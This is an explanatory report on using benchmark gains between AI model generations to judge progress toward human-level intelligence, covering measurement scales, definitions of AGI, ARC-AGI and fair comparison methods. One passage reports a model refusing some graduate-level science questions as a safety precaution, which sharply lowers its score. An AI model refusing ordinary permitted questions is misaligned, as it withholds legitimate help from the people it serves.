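# Measuring progress toward human-level intelligence by the gains between AI model generations

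## What is being compared, and what a measure would have to show

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models every few months, and these nearly always score higher than their predecessors on standard tests. Many people treat the size of those gains as a measure of progress toward human-level intelligence. They take a large gain as a sign that the goal is near and a small one as a sign that progress is stalling. Whether they are right depends on what kind of number a test score is and on what changes from one model to the next.

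### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. Training sets these weights, and no programmer writes down the rules by which the model works. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, hiding the next piece each time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true one more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well and has learned a good deal of grammar and fact.

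A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, continued whatever text it received, so users had to write out a pattern for it to follow. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools such as a web browser. They train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, and increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with GPT-3.5, users stopped showing the system a pattern and started telling an assistant what they wanted.

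According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, earlier gains in AI models came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. The gain between generations in 2026 may therefore have different causes from the gain in 2020.

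### Benchmarks and generations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the set as a shared framework for comparing models. One well-known benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, not much better than the 25% expected from random guessing, while GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Scores have little room to rise further, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them.

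A model generation is one of a developer's successive main models, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The names are less orderly than this sequence suggests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) explains that the number identifies the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna mark tiers of capability. It also calls GPT-5.6 Sol "a next-generation model". Ten weeks later, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced "a new generation of intelligence". The technology site Techzine calls naming conventions subjective and says that GPT-5.6 was not a new GPT-4. It also says that the new whole number in GPT-5 signalled a change of method. The numbering doesn't make the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 comparable with the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

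The kind of system that the GPT name refers to has also changed. GPT-3 was a single text predictor that could take in 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. GPT-5 combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that sends each question to one or the other. GPT-5.4, from the same family, handles about a million tokens and can search the internet. Afridi and colleagues argue that this complicates simple comparisons between models, because routing, tools and safety training are now part of what a test measures.

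### The inference and its three parts

The simplest version of the inference is that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was large and human level is only a few steps of that size away, so a few more generations will get there. Public talk about new models often comes close to this. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with something like human breadth, though definitions vary.) Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The size of the leap does not settle that question.

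The inference needs three claims to be true, and each can fail on its own:

1. There is a scale on which the gains between generations have a definite size.
2. Human level is a point on that same scale.
3. The trend will continue as far as that point.

The measured change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra ranges from a modest loss to a near-tripling of the score, depending on the test. The scores OpenAI published rose by 1.4 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They rose by 14.6 points on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and by 42.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, where models do scientific work at a computer's command line. Combined scores vary too. OpenAI's page listed a gain of 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Six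 days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) itself reported a gain of 6 points, on an index where Astra now stood at 53 instead of 61. The firm also found Astra about 45 rating points worse than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations.

Human level may not be a single point either. People differ in ability, so whoever makes the comparison has to specify which people they mean. Models also have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because leading systems match experts on graduate-level science questions but still fail at some basic tasks. A single point cannot represent a model that is above human level on one task and below it on another.

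The trend describes past gains. Even with a good scale and an agreed mark for human level, the gains could shrink or grow before models reached that level. Post-training also now produces much of the improvement that increases in size used to produce, so a line through past generations combines gains that had different causes.

### Three kinds of scale

Psychologists studied the question of when a gain has a definite size long before language models existed. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement and that the useful question is which kind one has. Apart from numbers used only as labels, like those on football shirts, there are three kinds of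 measurement.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the winner beat the runner-up but not by how much. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies his scheme to AI, uses the ranking of models on a leaderboard.

An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 0°C is set by convention at the freezing point of water, so it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

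A ratio scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale, for example, starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. In kelvins, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, so the warmer temperature is about 3.5% higher. Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales too.

Stevens suggests telling the kinds of scale apart by changing the numbers and checking whether they are still as useful. If adding a constant to every number leaves them just as useful, the scale has no true zero. If squaring every number leaves them just as useful, the scale does not have equal intervals either.

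| Question about a new model | What the numbers must have | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Is it better than the last one? | Order | Ordinal |
| Was this a bigger leap than the one before? | Equal intervals | Interval |
| How many more such leaps to human level? | Equal intervals, and a mark for human level | Interval |
| Is it twice as capable? | A true zero | Ratio |

A measure of progress should at least rank models consistently, and benchmarks mostly do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compares models' rankings rather than their scores. Its rankings agreed well with those of HELM, an established public evaluation project, on the multiple-choice benchmarks that both had used. On four benchmarks with free-form answers, the correlation averaged only 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement), probably because the two projects had formatted the questions differently. That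 figure is rough because only three models overlapped. Even a single benchmark may not give a clear ranking. The forum essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of two models on FrontierMath, one solving about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, the other 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on which problems one cares about.

Equal intervals are harder to establish. An MMLU percentage is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but people mostly use it as a proxy for knowledge and understanding, and nothing guarantees that equal gains in the score reflect equal gains in those. Which of two gains is larger can depend on the method of comparison. In percentage points, the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, at 11.5 against 3.8. Measured by the reduction in errors, the later gain was larger, because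 GPT-4.1 made 28% fewer errors than GPT-4, while GPT-3 made 17% fewer than GPT-2. Both methods rank the four models in the same order, and nothing in the benchmark favors one method over the other.

Claims that one model is two or three times as capable as another are even less reliable. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU is about twice GPT-3's 43.9%. But guessing alone earns 25%, and measured from that baseline GPT-4's score is more than three times GPT-3's, 61.4 points against 18.9. Zero ability might not correspond to either 0% or 25%, since a model that could do no better than guess on MMLU might still write a decent letter.

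The whole inference turns on the number of steps remaining. Write C₁ and C₂ for the scores of two successive generations and H for human level. If future steps are as large as the last one, the number still to go is

N = (H − C₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

Dividing the remaining gap by the last generation's gain to get N works on an interval scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies every reading by one constant and adds another, and both constants cancel out of the fraction, so N doesn't need a true zero. On an ordinal scale, N can be almost anything. Suppose two successive generations score 40% and 60% on a test, and the chosen group of people scores 90%. In percentage points, N is 30/20, or 1.5. If progress is measured in halvings of the error rate, the last generation cut errors from 60% to 40%, which is 0.58 of a halving, and reaching 10% takes two more halvings, so N is 3.4.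 With a new generation every two years, the gap would take three years to close by the first measure and almost seven by the second.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a dispute among test theorists. Some hold that the odds of a correct answer provide a real unit, so it is meaningful to say that one student's odds are twice another's. Others reply that stretching the scale of a hidden ability in any way that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. Stevens accepted that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, often with fruitful results. He noted that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the intervals are unequal, but nobody knows how unequal they are for language models.

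One can also measure something that already has units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is much less critical of quantities such as the length of task a model can complete than of what it calls grab-bags of questions. According to Lee, GPT-2 could complete only programming tasks that take a person about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours, some 5,400 times as long. Time has a true zero, so 5,400 is a valid ratio of times. It is a ratio of abilities only if a task that takes twice as long demands twice the ability, which would need a separate argument.

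Testing the inference therefore starts with a checkable definition of human level and a fair comparison of two generations on the same test. The next step is to choose a measure, which might be how well models predict text, a combined score from many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks they complete. One can then compare models with people, across the range of human abilities and on paid work, and look for the gains in revenue and productivity figures. Projection toward human level comes last because it depends on all the earlier steps.

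## Choosing a definition of human-level intelligence that can be checked

Counting the steps left to human level requires a score for human level, and most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) do not supply one. Whoever wants a definition that others can check has to settle four things:

1. The people. Typical adults, trained professionals and the best person in each field set three very different marks.
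2. The range of tasks. A model can pass on written questions and fail once the list includes running a shop or fixing a sink.
3. The conditions, meaning how much time each side gets, which tools it may use and whether it can learn on the job.
4. An observation that would settle the matter, agreed before anyone knows the result.

### Five definitions

The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition of AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. This covers an enormous range of tasks, but Gubrud didn't specify which people to compare the systems with, under what conditions, or by what test. Requiring a system to rival the brain in complexity and speed doesn't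 help either, since a system with a simpler or slower mechanism could match people at every task.

Shane Legg, who coined the same term independently in 2001 and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tried with Marcus Hutter to make the idea exact. Their 2007 paper, *Universal Intelligence*, drew on about 70 earlier definitions. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote the common core as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return, such as a person or a game-playing program. Legg and Hutter turned the phrase into a formula:

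Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is one environment, such as a game, which gives rewards for the agent's actions. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

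Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits (weight 1/8) and a complex one of 10 bits (weight 1/1,024). An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.125. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one scores about 0.101. The first agent ranks higher because a fifth of the simple environment's reward adds about 25 times as much to the score as the complex environment's full reward.

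Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. To find K(μ), one would have to show that no shorter program simulates the environment, which means running all the shorter programs. Some of these never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a theoretical ideal, and Legg later worked with Joel Veness on an approximation that samples random short programs. The formula also includes no human score, so even with a perfect calculation of a model's Υ, someone would have to calculate a person's Υ to judge whether the model had reached human level.

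François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. Enough training data can give a system skill at a known task, so a high score may reflect the data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. The definition therefore centers on learning on the job. Chollet's formal version relies on the same incomputable measure of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so he also built a practical test.

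OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Checking whether a system meets this definition requires deciding whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. If office work made up 40% of hours worked and 60% of wages, a system that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would meet the definition by wages but not by hours. The Charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means the average worker or the best one, or whether outperforming means doing better work or cheaper work. After GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no result for it on GDPval, a test built from paid work. That left open whether Astra met the company's definition.

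*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. Performance has five levels: "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (at least the 90th), "virtuoso" (at least the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow or general, where general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classifies the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI.

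Of the five definitions, this one is the most specific about which people AI is compared with. "Skilled" depends on the task, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The standard is stricter than it looks because nobody is better than half of lawyers at law, half of translators at translation and half of programmers at programming. A competent AGI would therefore be more broadly able than any person who has ever lived. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for others to fill in.

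| Definition | People | Tasks | Conditions | Settling observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Unspecified | Nearly all operations that need a human mind | None | None |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | None | Every environment a computer could simulate | Total reward only | A score nobody can calculate |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy | None |
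| Chollet (2019) | Set by the test | New tasks | Equal prior knowledge, limited experience | A test such as ARC-AGI |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | A percentile of skilled adults | Wide non-physical range, list left open | Mostly open | A percentile score, once someone fixes the tasks |

### ARC-AGI, a definition turned into a test

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs his practical test as a series of three benchmarks. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The puzzles in these benchmarks rely only on ideas that small children grasp, for example that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside, and use no language or outside knowledge.

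In ARC-AGI-1 the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules, and people take about 300 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal by playing.

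| Version | Released | Early AI result | Best result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (at launch) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup |

The early results in the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and most of the latest ones come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low the longest. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of hand-made rules, and for years larger language models barely improved on such scores. That changed in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score in the foundation's own competition, where programs must run offline, rose from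 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 follows directly from Chollet's idea. It counts the actions a player needs to finish each level when playing the game for the first time, including actions spent exploring but not thinking. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is (h/a)², capped slightly above the human score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first. If a model finishes only the first three levels of such a game and takes twice as many actions as people on each, it earns a quarter of the credit for those levels. They make up 6/15 of the game's total weight, so the model scores 10%.

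The score is a poor measure of gains between generations because it squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. If a model cuts its actions on a level from four times the human number to two times, its score rises from about 6% to 25%. If it halves them again, to match people, its score rises to 100%. The improvement in efficiency is the same, but the second gain in score is four times as large.

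At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human figure describes a group of testers as a whole. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them solved all of it, so as many as eight could fail a game that counts as solved by humans. The efficiency standard is based only on players who completed the level, which makes it harder to match than one based on everyone who tried.

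Models started far below that mark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% in March 2026 and that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% a few weeks later. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. GPT-6 Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

The two Astra figures differ only in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the foundation's standard harness, the model keeps the notes it writes but loses its hidden reasoning after every move. OpenAI objected to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and reported that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high with settings that kept the reasoning and summarized older material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that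 standard conditions without provider-specific features keep the comparison fair.

Custom software can hide a model's weakness. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings, however, contain nothing specific to these games, and the people in the foundation's tests could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The setup that preserves a model's reasoning therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, and it changes the ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that setup with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 100% with its reasoning preserved, gets 70.3%. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result.

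ARC Prize concluded in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had surpassed human parity on its measure of action efficiency. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from AI after models could solve the games, and admitted it was wrong. Once a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

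If the definition of human level included cost, Astra would still fall well short of it on this test. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

The foundation did not call Astra AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test focused on inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

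### Definitions in contracts

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, excluding any AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

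A profit threshold of $100 billion is much easier to check than intelligence, but it involves no comparison with people. A company could earn that much from a narrow product that everyone needs, or build a human-level system and lose money on it because competitors sell the same thing cheaply. The definition also requires only that a system be "capable" of earning the profit, so someone would have to forecast its earnings.

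In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify its claim, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so. The announcement did not give the criteria the experts would use. Although both companies had strong incentives to write a workable definition, they amended the deal again in April 2026 so that the payments no longer depend on AGI. The payments now run through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves.

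### Whether AI has already reached human level

Claims that AGI is already here are older than the latest models. In 2023, Noema's essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now known as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was general despite being slow and unreliable, and the essay argued that the models were also general despite their flaws.

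The most prominent version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and concludes that current language models meet it. Its four authors, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argue that there is no sharp line and that we should judge machines as we judge people, by accumulating evidence from what they do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and finally revolutionary scientific discovery. The authors held that models had met the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third,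 which few people reach. Models have since come closer to the third tier too. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced working with Anthropic's Claude.

Chen and colleagues deliberately use a lower bar than *Levels of AGI*. They compare a model with an individual person, who can be generally intelligent without being good at all three of law, translation and programming. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI is here comes from the choice of comparison group, and two people who choose differently can both be right.

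A deeper disagreement is over whether the amount of learning needed to acquire a skill should matter. Critics point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency of learning, so by his definition the player who took one year is more intelligent. No test result can decide between the two views, but a result like Astra's, in which a model learned new games in fewer moves than people do, narrows the practical gap. That comparison doesn't account for the vast amount of text on which the model trained beforehand.

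In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that behavior alone can never establish intelligence. A giant look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question would pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from another person's behavior, he added, we also know that a human brain produced it, and we lack that support for a machine. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in Nature to functionalism, the theory that what matters about a mind is what it does. This is a serious objection to calling models intelligent, but it matters much less for measuring capability, because it does not predict any task at which a model would fail. Maudlin also accepts that the look-up table would have to be larger than the visible universe,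 so a model that does well on new questions must be doing something other than looking up answers.

Daniel Story found a more relevant problem in the Nature article, which changes the range of tasks it counts partway through. It defines AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body, it dismisses the demand as a human-centered bias. Story replied that a disembodied alien who could talk by radio might well be intelligent but would not meet the article's definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to the loaded term AGI.

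In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, and his coauthors Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, are not the same as the real-world flexibility that AGI originally meant. If they are right, models should do much worse in messy jobs than their scores suggest. Researchers could test this by giving models such jobs.

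Others think the question itself is a mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that human intelligence is specialized and only seems general because people rarely notice the problems they cannot conceive of. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied in late 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No one does well in every possible environment, as Legg and Hutter's formula would require, but people can learn a very wide variety of things. If "human level" means a broad range of human abilities, the term still makes sense under Hassabis's distinction.

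Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard would replace intelligence with generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a whole distribution of tasks. They found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, did not consistently do better on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This is a good reason not to treat one puzzle test as a measure of overall ability. But someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks, and that choice can change which model ranks first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in humans. If so, "human level" could only be a list of separate thresholds.

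### Moving the goalposts

Chen and colleagues accuse skeptics of changing their criteria each time a model succeeds, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The usual reply is that the tests the models passed were poor, and that measurement improves when such flaws are found.

The history of ARC-AGI offers some support for the reply. The foundation suspects that developers' models had, deliberately or not, trained on large amounts of material resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' color numbering (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test's name. Skeptics who cite such evidence have a reason to distrust a score beyond disliking the result, unlike those who call a test worthless only because a model passed it.

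The foundation also kept its definition of AGI while it changed its tests, and it warned that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be final proof of AGI. But it describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap a moving target by definition, so no single test can show that the gap has closed. Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This gives a stopping point, although it depends on how hard people look for such tasks. ARC-AGI-4 will test whether the foundation keeps to this criterion. If ordinary people can't easily do the inventing that the new test requires, the foundation will have raised the human standard along with the difficulty.

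It is therefore fair to change a test when someone can show what was wrong with the old one, but not to change the comparison group or the range of tasks after a model succeeds. The simplest protection is to write down the test, the comparison group and the tasks beforehand. Burnell and colleagues propose a usable comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who get the same tasks, instructions and tools as the model. If the list of tasks is fixed and each task has a pass mark, such as the median person's score, human level can be defined as a set of scores and checked against a model's results.

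In this report, "human level" means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra has reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 when performance is measured by the number of actions, the model is allowed to keep its reasoning, and the comparison group is members of the public who completed the same levels. A different group, such as all professionals, or different tasks, such as a year of office work, would set a different human level and need a different test.

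## Comparing two model generations on the same test

When a new model scores higher than its predecessor, it may be the better model. It is also possible that someone corrected the questions, raised the computing limit or allowed more attempts. A fair comparison changes the model and keeps everything else the same:

1. Give both models the same version of the same questions, preferably ones that neither developer has seen.
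2. Use the same grader and the same scoring rule, including the rule for refusals.
3. Provide the same tools and instructions, and the same software connecting the model to the test.
4. Set the same limit on reasoning, whether in tokens, hours or dollars.
5. Allow the same number of attempts and count them in the same way.
6. Put error bars on the difference.

### How unequal conditions change the gain

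Correcting a test can raise scores as much as a new model does. The research group Epoch AI runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, whose hardest part is Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consulting firm Digital Applied, gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. Anyone who compared an older model's score on the old version with a newer model's score on the new one would credit the newer model with gains that came from correcting the test.

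The correction may not explain the whole jump. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 problems and the new one to about 29 of 40. Epoch AI repaired only 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, so GPT-5.5 would have had to solve every repaired problem for the correction alone to explain the jump. Luck or different settings probably also raised the score.

The scoring rule matters most when a model refuses to answer. Claude Fable 5 declines some scientific questions as a safety precaution. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one treats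 every refusal as a lack of knowledge.

Differences in tools and instructions can change a model's score substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. Some of these differences are easy to miss. For the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code without needless test files, but listed no such message for GPT-5.6 Sol.

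A larger reasoning budget helps models that can use it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on the tokens a model could use tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, strong models, so comparing one of these with an older model doesn't separate the effect of the better model from that of the larger budget.

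Developers often let each model use whatever budget suits it. OpenAI's launch table for Astra, for example, reports the highest score at any effort setting. Choosing the best of several runs also favors lucky results. If five settings were equally good and each result had an independent error of 5 points, the best of the five would be almost 6 points too high on average. Most of this bias cancels out when both models' scores are chosen the same way.

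Giving both models the same budget can also reveal a larger gain than the headline scores show. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Cutting both off at 40 minutes would probably widen the gap. Evaluators can avoid choosing a single budget by publishing scores at several.

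The effect of extra attempts is easy to see on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reported both models' results for one attempt and for success within four. Combining these gives four possible gains, in percentage points:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt (55.9%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, four attempts (68.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt (88.0%) | 32.1 | 19.3 |
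| GPT-6 Astra, four attempts (99.2%) | 43.3 | 30.5 |

Only the 32.1 and 30.5 figures are fair comparisons, because no simple formula converts between single-attempt and four-attempt scores. Sol failed 44.1% of single attempts. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in four attempts on about 96% of tasks (1 − 0.441⁴ ≈ 0.96). The actual figure was 68.7% because it kept failing the same tasks.

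A score from four attempts can be counted in different ways. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, gave a small open model 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 58 with a single answer, 62 when the most common of four answers counted, and 79 when at least one of the four had to be correct. A user who doesn't know the right answer can take the most common one but can't pick out the correct one, so 79 overstates how many problems the model solves in practice.

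Even under identical conditions, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test. For a proportion p of n questions answered correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on 48 Tier 4 problems, with a standard error of about 6 points, and 38% on the 290 easier FrontierMath problems, with a standard error of about 3 points. At scores around 19% on the smaller set, two models with independent errors would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

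Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a better test than comparing their total scores. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong count. Kaliaperumal applied such a test to the two methods that scored 58 and 62 and got a p-value of 0.48. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time.

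### A worked example with 615 business questions

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the cleaner comparisons between model generations. It uses 615 questions from 238 business-school cases, in fields from accounting to ethics. The tasks include valuing a luxury carmaker at its public offering and advising on the promotion of a brilliant but uncooperative hospital doctor. Each question has a checklist based on the instructor's solution.

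The models read the whole case and answered once, without tools. A fixed grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked every item on the checklist as met or not met. The benchmark uses two scoring rules:

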